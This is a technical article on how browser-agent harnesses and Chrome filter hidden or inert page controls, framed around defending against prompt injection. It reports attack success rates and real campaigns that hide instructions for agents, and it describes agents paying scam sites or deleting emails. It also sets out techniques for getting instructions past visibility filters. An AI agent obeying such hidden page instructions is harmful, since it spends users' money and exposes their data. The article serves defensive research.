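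In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported on 123 test cases in 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them, in a mode where Claude worked without asking the user for most approvals. The safeguards revised the model's instructions, blocked some categories of website, and added early versions of classifiers (programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data).

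A separate "challenge" set covered four types of browser-specific attack, including hidden form fields and instructions in a page's address or tab title. On this set, the new safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero. The post does not give results for hidden fields alone. Anthropic had designed the safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the zero is weak evidence of how well they would work against attacks the company had not anticipated.

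Later versions did better against a stronger attacker. Anthropic built an automated attacker, which it describes as trying and combining many techniques known to work, and gave it 100 attempts in each environment. The attacker succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent of the time when the model had improved safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) lists an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

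This is a large improvement, and it counts against the idea that more capable models are always easier to attack. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2 per cent could still produce no successes. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing at random, so *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues) uses an agent that adapts its attacks.

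Attack success rates also depend heavily on the agent's environment and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding test. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1 per cent.

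Other companies' models differ widely too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a general test in which the attacker had 15 attempts. The attack success rate was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is not specific to browsers, so these figures can't be compared directly with the zero above, but they show that a harness developer who lets customers choose the model can't count on Opus 5's resistance.

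### Campaigns and demonstrations in 2026

Attackers have also put hidden text for agents on live sites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company found. Paganini (2026) covered them in July in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*.

In one campaign, attackers set up a site that posed as documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. They placed text far off the left edge of the window, telling agents that they needed a three-dollar developer licence. They repeated the claim in the page's JSON-LD, a block of structured data that search engines use to interpret a page. An agent that reads the accessibility tree would receive the off-screen text but not the JSON-LD, while one that reads the raw HTML would receive both.

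Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it on the site with 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used no real money, and Zscaler deliberately set no spending limit, though a limit might not have helped much. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen such small sums to stay within agents' typical limits.

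The experiment can't show how much the hiding contributed. The site displayed the same payment options to people, so a model could have paid because of the visible content. There is also no evidence that the site tricked a real agent. The payments in the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier schemes.

The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden block near the bottom of the page contained instructions for models to treat the fake site as the official one. When Zscaler also gave the models the real site, none accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when given other sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site. A harness can therefore reduce this risk without detecting the hidden text, by giving the model a known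 address for comparison.

Security researchers have since demonstrated attacks on the main commercial agents. By August 2026, Forkast had reported on one called Intent Collision, which compromised Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a page with invisible instructions, such as white text on white or a transparent overlay. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* describes related attacks on Atlas and Claude in Chrome that moved between the user's logged-in tabs to reach email, files and accounts. Asking the user for approval did not stop every attack. The research did not confirm that criminals were using these attacks widely.

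These demonstrations don't necessarily contradict Opus 5's July results, because they show that at least one attack worked, while a benchmark measures how often a fixed set of attacks works.

### Visible attacks and pages served only to agents

Even if a harness removed every hidden element, attackers could still put instructions for the agent in visible text. In Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, before it added new safeguards, one successful attack used an email that appeared to come from the user's employer and asked for emails to be deleted. Claude deleted them without asking the user first. Unit 42 found a fake betting site that put its instructions in the footer as ordinary text, where few people would read them. A user who isn't watching the screen won't notice visible text either, so an attacker may not need to hide it.

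Some attacks on agents contain no instructions for a model. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that research has concentrated on prompt injection and overlooked the tricks that websites have long used on people. It lists 20 attacks of both kinds, of which its researchers implemented 18 and reproduced 14 across four major models. Ten older web threats reappeared, often in a more damaging form, because the agent could not tell a step in its task from a step in a scam. A filter for hidden elements would not remove a fake login page, for example, because the page has to be visible to fool a person.

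A site can also send an agent a different page from the one it sends a person. The server receives the visitor's network address and the browser's identification, and a script in the page can look for signs of automation, such as clicks with no mouse movement before them. If the visitor seems to be an agent, the site can show it a page with the attacker's text in full view. That page will pass every check for opacity, position or size because nothing on it is hidden. A site owner or the author of a script that runs in the page can do this, but a commenter usually can't.

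Attackers already use timing in a similar way against security scanners. On the scam page with 24 injections, Unit 42 found a script that waited before decoding its text, so an automated scan might finish first.

A harness could load the page a second time under another identity and compare the two versions, but legitimate sites can also differ between the two loads, because prices, advertisements and recommendations change and the second visitor would not be logged in. Running the agent in the user's own browser makes it harder for a site to identify, since it shares the user's network address and cookies, although its behaviour may still reveal that it is an agent. Attacks are also difficult to investigate afterwards, because a user who opens the same address sees the harmless version. In the Environmental Injection Attack, the malicious field also deleted itself after use. Unless the harness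 saved the snapshots it gave the model, there may be nothing left to examine.

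## Building the list of controls the agent may use

Most harnesses that give the model a page snapshot build it in roughly these steps:

1. Collect data about the page from its HTML, from the browser's debugging interface or from a script that runs inside the page.
2. Leave out the elements that count as hidden.
3. Work out which of the remaining elements are controls.
4. Give each control a name, such as the words on a button.
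5. Number the controls and store which element each number refers to.
6. Write out the result as text for the model.

Harnesses differ most in what they count as hidden. Some check whether an element is visible on the page, and others check whether a screen reader would receive it.

It is also hard to tell which elements are controls, because a script can turn an ordinary container into a button. *enhanced snapshot*, a file in the code of Browser Use, checks whether Chrome flags each element as clickable and what the mouse pointer looks like over it. A site can give any element the hand-shaped pointer, so using the pointer as a clue can add elements to the list that do nothing when clicked.

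### Extracting only the text

The simplest method is to keep the page's text and discard everything else. The model then has no controls to choose from, so this method suits tools that only read pages.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested the method on an AI system he runs at home. In September 2026 he briefly published a fake council page about bin collections. People reading it saw that a subscription cost £52 a year. The page also contained six instructions for any AI that read it, such as emailing his configuration files to an outside address or telling him the subscription was free.

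Four of the six pieces of text reached the model. The extractor keeps the text in the HTML without applying the page's styles, so it passed on a block with `display: none`, white text on a white background, and the contents of a one-pixel element that was also hidden from screen readers. It also passed on a note in plain view. It dropped an HTML comment and an image's alt text (the description for people who can't see the image) because neither is ordinary page text.

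The model didn't follow any of the four instructions. Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, including a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time he got the correct price and a list of the instructions, labelled as untrusted. He then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

Three runs on one page are too few to show how often a model would resist, and Saxton doesn't rely on its resistance. Once any part of his system reads a web page, a program outside the model stops that part from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run. The extractor finding is more general, because any extractor that ignores styles will pass on text they hide.

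### Requesting Chrome's accessibility tree

Chrome prepares a separate page representation for its own built-in agent, but any harness can request the accessibility tree through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind the browser's developer tools. Developers can inspect the same tree by hand in those tools, which can display it in place of the DOM, as described in Chrome for Developers' *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools*.

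In Chromium's definition of the protocol, the command `getFullAXTree` returns the tree for one frame at a time, so a harness has to repeat it for each embedded frame. Each node in the tree comes with a role, a name, usually a number that links it to a DOM element, and a flag called `ignored`. If the flag is set, screen readers do not receive the node, and Chrome can list its reasons. The protocol defines 17 reasons, and these matter most for an agent:

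| Chrome's reason | What it means | Could a person use the element? |
|---|---|---|
| `inertElement`, `inertSubtree` | the element, or one around it, is inert | no |
| `activeModalDialog` | a modal dialog is open in front of it | no |
| `activeAriaModalDialog` | the author has labelled an open pop-up as modal, which does not block the page by itself | possibly |
| `ariaHiddenElement`, `ariaHiddenSubtree` | the author set `aria-hidden` on the element or on one around it | yes, if it is on screen |
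| `notRendered` | the browser has not laid it out, for example because of `display: none` | no |
| `notVisible` | its style is `visibility: hidden` | no |

A harness can use these reasons to distinguish inert buttons from `aria-hidden` ones. It can leave out the inert "Place order" button behind the shop's cookie dialog and still offer the agent the `aria-hidden` duplicate in the bottom bar.

However, none of the 17 reasons covers zero opacity, an off-screen position or being covered by another element, so the tree includes both "Delivery notes" and "Skip to payment". The nodes don't contain a size or position, so a harness has to request the layout separately to locate a control. Chromium classes this part of the protocol as experimental and the list of reasons as optional, so a harness needs a safe default for ignored nodes without any reasons.

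Another command, `queryAXTree`, searches for nodes by name and role and includes ignored nodes in its results. If a harness uses it to find a button called "Place order" while the dialog is open, the results will include the blocked button, and the harness will have to check the flag to exclude it.

The accessibility tree would have let through three of Saxton's six instructions, one fewer than his extractor did. It drops the comment, the `display: none` block and the one-pixel element, but keeps the white text and the visible note. It also keeps the alt text that the extractor removed, because the tree uses alt text as an image's name.

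Automation tools add their own filters. Puppeteer, a tool that controls Chrome from code, leaves "uninteresting" nodes and embedded frames out of its snapshots by default, according to its documentation page *SnapshotOptions interface*. Leaving out frames removes many advertisements, but it also removes card forms that a payment company serves in a frame, so an agent may be unable to pay.

An element can also be in the tree without having any size. Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* explains that if neither a node nor any of its children has a size, Chromium gives the node the box of its nearest ancestor that has one and marks the node as offscreen. This lets screen-reader users still find the node, but an agent that clicked the middle of that box would click somewhere on the ancestor.

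### Playwright's recomputed tree

Playwright used to give developers access to the browser's accessibility tree through a class described in Playwright's *Accessibility*. According to Playwright's *Release notes*, version 1.57 removed the class after three years of deprecation. The snapshots that agents now use come from a script that goes through the DOM and applies accessibility rules itself. The results are similar across browsers, but the script includes only the rules that Playwright's developers have written into it.

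Those rules have changed several times, not always for reasons to do with agents. The script once skipped any element made invisible by its opacity, along with everything inside it. The change *fix webkit visibility check in aria matcher* replaced that check with one that ignores opacity. Its title describes a WebKit fix, but the change also meant that a field at zero opacity would appear in the snapshot.

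A 2025 change, *do not include hidden elements in aria snapshot*, made the script skip any element that is not visible and has nothing inside it to list. The test for the change puts three buttons on a page, gives the middle one no width or height, and checks that only the other two appear in the snapshot.

According to a comment in the code, the reason is that nobody can interact with such elements, but this isn't always true. The same change removed a text box from the expected snapshot of CodeMirror, a code editor that receives typing through a field the user can't see. An agent that relies on the snapshot to find that field would no longer know where to type.

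The current rule for agents seems to be looser. *Playwright Accessibility Snapshot Format*, an unofficial set of notes on the code, describes an "AI" mode that keeps an element if it is visible on the page or if a screen reader would receive it, and a mode for generating tests that requires both. The shop's duplicate "Place order" button is visible, so an AI-mode snapshot should include it, even though Chrome's own tree does not.

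According to the notes, only elements a user could interact with get an identifier. Headings get identifiers too, so this seems to mean roughly that the element has a size and its styles let it receive mouse input. Names can be up to 900 characters long, which leaves plenty of room for an instruction.

### Inert buttons in Playwright

Playwright treats `aria-hidden` and `inert` differently when it searches for elements by role and name. *Elements with an inert="" attribute aren't hidden from the accessibility tree* (issue 36938, reported by thedatadev) describes a test on version 1.49.1 that searched for two buttons, one inside an `aria-hidden` container and the other inside an inert container. Playwright should find neither, because browsers keep both out of the accessibility tree. It skipped the button in the `aria-hidden` container but returned the inert one.

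Role queries and snapshots use the same file of accessibility rules, so snapshots probably have the same gap. The snapshot format also has no marker for inertness. It can label a button as disabled, but an inert button looks the same to the model as a working one.

Playwright's release notes from version 1.55 to 1.65 mention no change to how role queries or snapshots treat inert content. In version 1.65, however, actions such as clicking and typing now wait for the element to stop being inert, and fail if it doesn't within the time limit. The model can still choose an inert button from the list, but an ordinary Playwright click will not press it. This is safer, though an agent may waste time on a control it should never have been offered.

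The same version changed Playwright's snapshots and names of controls to leave out some text that the browser doesn't render. This includes text placed directly inside a closed `<details>` element, which is a section that the user can expand. An attacker could have used snapshots that included such text to send it to the model without showing it to the user.

Developers who use Playwright's code through another package may not get these fixes until someone updates that package's copy. For example, the Rust package browser-use, which is separate from the Python framework Browser Use, builds its list with a script based on Playwright's.

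A site can also interfere with a script that runs alongside the page's own scripts. servo-fetch, a library for extracting web content, uses such a script to detect zero opacity and clipping, which its accessibility tree doesn't report. According to a comment in the code, the page can tamper with the browser functions the script relies on. For example, a malicious page could replace the function that reports an element's styles with one that always gives an opacity of 1.

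The library's script copies these functions before using them, but this helps only if the page hasn't already replaced them. A harness can avoid the problem by running its script in an isolated world, a separate script environment that shares the page's elements but not its functions. Data requested through the DevTools Protocol doesn't depend on the page's functions.

The list can also include items that aren't page elements. WebMCP, an experimental browser feature, lets a page register functions for agents to call. According to the notes for version 1.64, Playwright's server for agents offers these functions to the model by default. A function has no position or opacity, so the checks for hidden elements don't apply to it. Developers who want the agent to use only what is on the page have to turn the feature off with `--no-webmcp`.

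### Browser Use and BrowserGym

Browser Use combines several of these methods. A copy of its code on Glama, a directory of AI tools, shows that it simultaneously requests from Chrome the DOM, the accessibility tree of every frame, the scale of the screen, and a layout snapshot with each element's styles, box and place in the drawing order. It then matches the results by element. If a result is still missing after a retry, Browser Use raises an error instead of building a list from partial data.

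An element passes the visibility test if it meets these conditions:

- its own styles don't include `display: none`, `visibility: hidden` or an opacity of zero;
- it has a box on the page;
- the box is at least partly within the width of the window, and no more than 1,000 pixels above or below it.

For an element in an embedded frame, the test repeats the position check for each frame around it.

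The test removes the shop's "Delivery notes" field, but an attacker could get it past the test with a small change. Making an element transparent also hides everything inside it, but the inner elements' own opacity values stay at 1. The field therefore passes if the attacker makes its container transparent instead. The field also passes if it is very faint rather than fully transparent.

The position check is stricter in some directions than others. It drops "Skip to payment", which the shop moved far to the left. Many sites instead place such links just above the top of the page, where they pass because of the 1,000-pixel margin. The margin lets the agent see controls a short scroll away, but it also admits text above the top of the page, where nobody can scroll. An attacker could put an instruction 500 pixels above the page, and it would count as visible.

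White text on a white background also passes, although Chrome could supply data to detect it. The layout request has one option for background colours, blended from overlapping elements, and another for text opacity, but Browser Use turns both off. With both on, a harness could look for text close in colour to its background or made invisible by a transparent container.

Browser Use filters out covered elements by default. Chrome numbers elements in the order it draws them, so a harness can compare their boxes and find those beneath something drawn later. This helps with the many pop-ups that are ordinary elements with a large grey layer behind them.

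The shop's cookie dialog leaves "Place order" in sight, so the inert button passes the visibility test. Browser Use could catch this with Chrome's `ignored` flag, which it stores for each element, but the visibility test doesn't use the flag. The code also discards Chrome's reasons for ignoring an element, so later steps can't tell an inert button from an `aria-hidden` one.

By default, this part of the code doesn't enter frames from other websites. Like Puppeteer's default, this keeps out advertisements and some payment forms. The code processes at most 100 frames, nested up to five deep.

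BrowserGym, the research toolkit that starts from Chrome's tree, leaves more of the decision to the developer, who can choose a visibility score below which the harness drops an element. According to its 2024 changelog, each element with an identifier gets a visibility score between 0 and 1, a box, and a flag for whether it is clickable. In the changelog's example, a clickable element 12 pixels wide and 20 high has a score of 0.6. If the score measures how much of the box is in view, "Skip to payment" would score 0, but the transparent "Delivery notes" field could still score 1.

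BrowserGym can also draw each element's box and identifier on the screenshot, a technique called Set-of-Marks, to show the model what each identifier refers to. A numbered box around a blank space is a clue that the page contains an invisible field, and a text snapshot would not provide that clue.

Some harnesses limit the list to the current window. *utils webarena*, a code file for the WebArena set of test tasks on realistic websites, gets the position and size of each node in the accessibility tree from Chrome. It has an option to remove every node outside the window. This keeps the list short, but the agent has to scroll to find anything further down, such as a delivery charge below the order button.

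### The checkout page under each method

The table applies these rules to the example shop. The first results column covers the page while the cookie dialog is open, and the others cover it after the dialog has closed. All the methods include the dialog while it is open and the main "Place order" button afterwards.

| Method | "Place order" behind the open dialog | "Delivery notes" | "Skip to payment" | Duplicate "Place order" |
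|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | text only | label only | text only | text only |
| Chrome's tree, without ignored nodes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Playwright, AI mode | probably | yes | yes | yes |
| Browser Use's visibility test | yes | no | no | yes |
| Chrome's tree and Browser Use's test combined | no | no | no | no |

Text extraction also keeps the words of the cookie dialog after the user has closed it, because the dialog is still in the HTML. A model given that text might respond as if the dialog were still open.

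Playwright's list is the longest because an element needs to pass only one of two tests. If a harness requires an element to pass both Chrome's rules and Browser Use's, the list contains only the main "Place order" button. This keeps out the blocked button and the invisible field, but it would fail on a site whose only order button has `aria-hidden` set.

### What a visibility filter loses

Sites add hidden text to give screen-reader users information that other people get from a page's appearance. A model that reads only a text snapshot doesn't get that visual information either, so it often needs the hidden text too.

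Suppose a shop crosses out an old price of £60 next to a new price of £45, and puts the words "old price" off-screen before the £60 for screen-reader users. If the harness removes the hidden words and the snapshot doesn't record the line through the £60, the model has no indication of which price applies.

A filter that removes hidden text can also remove the names of visible buttons. For example, a search button may show only a magnifying glass, with the word "Search" in off-screen text inside it. If the harness filters out that text before working out the button's name, the model receives a numbered button with no description. Harness developers can prevent this by working out names before filtering, so that visible controls keep names that come from hidden text.

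Attackers can hide an instruction in the label of a visible control as easily as in a separate paragraph. Limiting the length of labels would reduce this risk, since most legitimate labels are a few words long.

### What an accessibility filter lets in

An accessibility filter keeps transparent fields, and browser bugs such as the Safari fault Wilcox reported can let in blocked content. A more common problem for an agent is that the filter accepts the names the page's author declared without checking them.

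The `aria-label` attribute, for example, replaces a button's visible words in the accessibility tree with a name the site chooses. A dishonest site could give the name "Continue without subscribing" to a button that reads "Subscribe for £20 a month". A harness that uses the accessibility tree would show the model only that name. The model would have no sign that pressing the button costs money, though a user watching the screen would see this plainly.

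Chromium's protocol can report where an element's name came from, such as an attribute, the element's contents or a related element. It can also list the sources it did not use because another took priority. The harness can use this information to detect when the attribute and the contents disagree, then show the model both or ask the user before clicking.

W3C's accessibility guidelines already require a control's name to include its visible text, so most legitimate sites should pass a check for this. The check will raise some false alarms, for example when a close button displays only a cross but is named "Close". The harness should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason for caution, not as proof of an attack.

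### Different rules for different actions

A harness can apply different filters to different types of control. Following an invisible link usually does little damage, but typing into an invisible text field is riskier, as the Environmental Injection Attack showed. A harness could keep off-screen links in the list, allow clicks on transparent checkboxes, and refuse to type into text fields the user cannot see.

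The last rule would block editors such as CodeMirror, so the harness would need exceptions for them. It could ask the user the first time it finds an invisible field on a site, or it could let the agent type and then check that the text appears somewhere on the screen. However, a malicious script might read the text before that check.

To apply rules like these, the harness has to store more than the element each identifier refers to. It could cover most of the cases above by also storing Chrome's reasons for ignoring the element, the element's opacity (including that of its containers), its bounding box and the source of its name. Playwright can now add bounding boxes to its snapshots, which would show that "Skip to payment" is far outside the window. Since version 1.63, it can also record a snapshot and a screenshot at every action and display them side by side, which would help a developer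 investigate an attack afterwards.

Even a detailed list can be outdated by the time the agent clicks, so the harness has to check the control again at that point. The list also doesn't record who added an element. Chrome reports which frame a node belongs to, but if an advertiser's script adds a field directly to a shop's page, that field belongs to the same frame as the shop's own fields.

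## How Chrome marks controls for its built-in agent

Gemini in Chrome, Google's browser assistant, includes an AI agent. Chrome describes pages to this agent in its own format, Annotated Page Content (APC). A harness outside the browser has to use the accessibility tree, layout and styles to infer whether a control is usable. Chrome can read this information directly from its rendering engine, along with facts that are hard to get from outside, such as whether a script responds to clicks on an element.

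APC leaves out fewer elements than Browser Use does. It attaches clues to each element and leaves the decision to whatever reads them.

### The layout tree as a starting point

According to *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, a readme in Chromium's public source code, Chrome builds its description of a page from the layout tree, the set of boxes the browser has sized and positioned for display. The description therefore leaves out buttons with `display: none` and hidden form inputs, because they have no boxes, but it should include elements that are transparent, off-screen or the same colour as their background.

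The developers aim to include everything a user can see in the window or reach by scrolling or searching. Chrome's find-in-page can open sections that have no layout yet, such as those with `hidden="until-found"`, but APC originally left these out. Khushal Sagar, a Chromium engineer, reasoned that the description should include any text a user can reach with find-in-page, and fixed this in Blink, Chrome's rendering engine. Chrome now lays out these sections when it builds the description, much as find-in-page does when it searches them. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a closed section and have it reach the model before the user opens the section.

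The readme lists canvas, SVG and video as missing from APC, but the data format now has fields for all three, so the readme is probably out of date. Chrome records only a canvas's width and height, so text that an attacker draws on it doesn't reach the model through APC, though it would show up in a screenshot.

### What Chrome records about each element

Chromium (2023) defines the format in a file that Google generates from its internal code and copies into the public source. The format has two modes. The default mode covers the page's content, such as text, links, images and form fields. The actionable mode adds the position of every element and the information an agent needs to interact with it. A change in Chromium's *blink* made positions optional, because finding the visible box of every element takes a lot of computation and some features may not need it.

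In the actionable mode, these are the most useful records for deciding whether a person could use a control:

| What Chrome records | What it can tell a harness |
|---|---|
| A number for the element, valid while its document stays loaded | which element an action refers to |
| An outer box, which ignores clipping by the window or by surrounding elements | where the element is, even if the user would have to scroll to it |
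| A visible box, after clipping | whether any part of the element is on screen |
| The element's place in the drawing order | whether something may be covering it |
| Its ARIA role, and any label from attributes such as `aria-label` | what the author declares it to be |
| Whether it can take focus, and whether the Tab key reaches it | whether a keyboard user could get to it |
| Reasons to think it is clickable or disabled | whether it is likely to respond |

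The two boxes would show that the shop's "Skip to payment" link is off-screen, because its outer box would be far to the left of the window and its visible box would be empty. Chrome records the drawing order only for elements in the window. It also numbers each document separately, so a harness can't directly compare the drawing order of a control in an embedded frame with that of a control in the surrounding page.

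APC stores an element's label separately from the page's visible text, so a harness should be able to compare the two and catch a misleading `aria-label`, such as "Continue without subscribing" on a button that starts a paid subscription.

APC has no field for opacity or background colour. It records text colour, but white text is suspicious only on a white background. A harness that relies on APC alone can't distinguish the shop's invisible "Delivery notes" field from an ordinary one. It would have to check the field's position against a screenshot, which Chrome can send with the description.

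### Reasons to treat an element as clickable

Chrome used to record a single yes or no for whether an element was clickable. Chromium's developers have marked that field for removal and now list reasons instead. Sixteen are in use, and they draw on several kinds of evidence:

- the element itself, if it is a native form control or contains text the user can edit;
- scripts that respond to clicks, other mouse events or key presses on it;
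- ARIA attributes, such as a button role or a state that shows whether a menu is open;
- other settings, such as a hand-shaped pointer, a style that changes on hover, a `tabindex` or autocomplete.

A click handler is good evidence because it shows that the site has code ready to respond. An outside harness may not be able to find one easily, since a script in a page can't normally list the handlers that other scripts have attached. Checking for handlers also misses some buttons, because many sites attach one handler to a large container, rather than to each button, and use it to work out which button the user clicked.

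The other clues help Chrome find such buttons but are less reliable. Chromium's developers advise giving hover styles relatively little weight, because Chrome can't tell what those styles change.

### Reasons to treat an element as disabled

The format lists five reasons for thinking that an element is disabled:

| Reason | What Chrome has found | Does the browser itself block the click? |
|---|---|---|
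| Disabled | the `disabled` attribute | yes |
| ARIA disabled | the `aria-disabled` attribute | no |
| Cursor not allowed | a style that shows a "not allowed" pointer over the element | no |
| ARIA hidden | `aria-hidden` on the element or on one around it | no |
| Presentational role | an ARIA role of `none` or `presentation`, which marks an element as having no meaning of its own | no |

Chromium's developers call these reasons hints. Only the `disabled` attribute reflects a limit the browser enforces. The others record what the site's author has declared or shown visually, and the control may still work. The format has no reason for `inert`, a modal dialog or `pointer-events: none`, although each can stop a mouse click from reaching the control.

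Dejan, a search marketing agency, lists only `disabled`, `aria-disabled` and the pointer style in its undated description of APC. The other two reasons match a proposal that Chromium's engineers discussed in March 2026.

### The argument over aria-hidden

The proposal came from Leventhal (2026), in *[APC] Obey aria-hidden*. Aaron Leventhal, an engineer at Google, had written code that removed `aria-hidden` elements and everything inside them from APC. He asked Sagar, who was reviewing the code, whether Chrome should instead keep them in the list and mark them as disabled.

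Sagar asked whether find-in-page could reach text inside an `aria-hidden` element. If so, he doubted that removal was right, because the team's principle was to keep whatever a user could find that way. Leventhal confirmed that find-in-page could reach such text.

Leventhal himself argued that Chrome should not go against what a site's author intends. ARIA attributes never change how the browser draws or runs a page, so their purpose is to express that intent. He cited `aria-disabled` as a precedent, because APC already marks buttons with that attribute as disabled even though they still receive clicks.

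Sagar asked what happens when a user clicks an `aria-hidden` element. Leventhal replied that hit testing finds it, just as it finds an `aria-disabled` one. On 12 March, they agreed to keep the content in the tree, mark it as hit-testable and add a disabled reason for `aria-hidden`.

Sagar's principle works better for the shop's second "Place order" button. The user can see and press the button, so if it were removed from APC, APC would no longer match the screenshot. Leventhal's argument is weaker here because the shop used `aria-hidden` only to keep screen-reader users from encountering a duplicate, and still wanted sighted customers to press the button.

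His argument is stronger for sites that build their own pop-ups. Many of these sites set `aria-hidden` on the rest of the page while a pop-up is open, so the attribute marks controls that the site's author doesn't want anyone to use until the pop-up closes. A disabled reason would warn the model about those controls.

A model that receives the specific reason can tell these cases apart by checking whether a pop-up is open, but software that reads only APC's older yes-or-no "disabled" field can't. That field is still in the format, though Chromium's developers plan to replace it with the list of reasons. If Chrome sets the field for `aria-hidden` controls, software that relies on it may fail to press a working button.

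The choice makes little difference to prompt injection, because attackers can leave the attribute off any text they want the agent to read. But removal would have caught some attempts that the compromise lets through, such as the instruction Saxton hid from screen readers.

### After the agreement

Leventhal posted revised code on 23 March. Dominic Farolino, who was reviewing the security of data passed between Chrome's processes, approved it the same day, but Sagar still had two objections.

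The first was to the "content hidden" role, which the new code gave to everything inside an `aria-hidden` element. Chrome uses this role for text that has no layout but that a search can reveal, as in an `until-found` section. On 12 March, Sagar had already questioned using it here. The shop's second order button is visible, so the role would have given the model false information about what the user could see.

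Sagar also wanted the team to run an evaluation first, to check that the new marks didn't make results worse. A model that sees "disabled" on a working button may give up on a task it used to finish. On 24 March another reviewer, Xiaochen Zhou, agreed and suggested putting the change behind a setting that is off by default. The available copy of the discussion ends there, with Sagar's objections unresolved and no approval from the code owners.

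It is unclear whether Chromium merged the code. By June 2026, Chromium's data definition included the reasons for `aria-hidden` and for presentational roles, but Chrome may not fill them in. Google copies the definition file from its internal source, so the format can change before the browser does. The new behaviour could also be switched off by default. A developer could check whether a given version of Chromium fills in the reasons by adding a page with an `aria-hidden` button to the content extraction tests mentioned in the readme.

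### Inert controls

The find-in-page principle leaves open what APC should do with inert content. Chrome's text search checks whether text is inert, which is the subject of Chromium's *Make find-in-page inert check look at flat tree*, so a user can't normally find inert text by searching. But inert text may be visible, and APC is also meant to include what the user can see. Inert elements keep their boxes in the layout tree, so the shop's "Place order" button should stay in the description while the cookie dialog is open.

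The inert button probably isn't marked as disabled. Chromium's developers note that the yes-or-no field doesn't apply to elements that ignore events, such as those with `pointer-events: none`. Hit testing treats inert elements the same way, and the list of reasons has no entry for them.

The definition also doesn't specify whether Chrome still lists reasons for thinking that such a button is clickable. Leaving them out is safer, because the model then has no sign that the button responds. If Chrome does list them, the model has little to distinguish the blocked button from a working one.

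A harness could detect inert controls by checking whether each control can take focus, since inert ones can't. If APC lists a native button as unfocusable and gives no disabled reason, the button is probably inert or behind a modal dialog. This works only if Chrome accounts for inertness when it fills in the focus field, which a developer should test first.

The table shows what the documentation implies for the example shop.

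| Element | In APC | Clue that a user may not be able to see or use it | Disabled reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place order" behind the open dialog | yes | it can't take focus | none |
| "Delivery notes" | yes | none | none |
| "Skip to payment" | yes | its visible box is empty | none |
| Duplicate "Place order" | yes | none, since it works | ARIA hidden, if Chrome uses the new reason |

The most worrying result is "Delivery notes", an invisible field that Chrome would record like any other text box, as a native control with editable text and a normal position. In the Environmental Injection Attack, fields like this captured what the agent typed.

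### Whether the disabled mark blocks an action

According to the data definition, disabled elements are "still valid action targets". The mark therefore doesn't stop the agent from choosing one.

The check that Chrome runs in the browser process before sending an action to the page doesn't use the mark either. In Chromium's code, the browser looks up the target in its last description of the page, then passes on only the element's number and its two boxes. If the model gives a number that isn't in that description, the browser logs this and continues. Leventhal's original plan to remove `aria-hidden` elements would have kept their numbers from the model, but this check would not have rejected an action that used one.

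Chrome could still refuse the click later, in the process that runs the page, which is where Chromium's *click tool* (2025) runs. The data definition and the browser's check don't show whether it does. The answer matters more for `aria-disabled` and `aria-hidden` controls, which can respond to a click, than for controls with the `disabled` attribute, where an ordinary mouse click does nothing anyway.

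It is also uncertain how much of this information reaches the model. The readme describes a Markdown version of APC in which elements can carry their numbers, but doesn't mention disabled reasons for that version. Google may also process the page description before the model reads it. Chromium's *[APC] Use actionable annotated page content for submission verification* refers to a server-side parser that needs the data from the actionable mode. If the agent's data takes a similar route, the reasons Gemini receives can't be determined from the browser's public code.

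WebKit's developers chose to return an error for interactions with disabled or read-only controls in a feature labelled AutoFill Debugging. Hsieh (2026), in *[AutoFill Debugging] Interactions over disabled/readonly controls should fail with a descriptive error* reported the issue in February, and WebKit committed a fix the same day. The report doesn't mention AI agents, but the approach would suit them. A model that tries to press a disabled "Place order" button and gets an explanation can look for a required field it missed, whereas a click that does nothing and returns no error may lead it to try again.

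An agent's harness could return such an error for every control with the `disabled` attribute, since this would block nothing that a user could do. Applying the same rule to `aria-hidden` would block the shop's duplicate button, so a hint is better there. But the harness can't rely on a hint to prevent dangerous actions, because text on the page may lead the model to ignore it.

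## Carrying out a click so that the page's limits apply

A model can ignore a "disabled" hint, but the browser can still block the click, depending on how the harness sends it. This applies to the shop's main "Place order" button while the cookie dialog makes it inert.

### Five routes to an order

| Route | What the browser checks | What happens while the dialog is open |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse click at the button's position | hit testing, which skips inert elements | the click lands on something else, and no order goes through |
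| Key press with the button focused | whether the button can take focus | the focus stays in the dialog, and so does the key press |
| Script click | whether the button is `disabled` | the order goes through |
| Setting a field's value in code | nothing | the new value becomes part of the order |
| Submitting the form in code | required fields at most, depending on the method | the order goes through |

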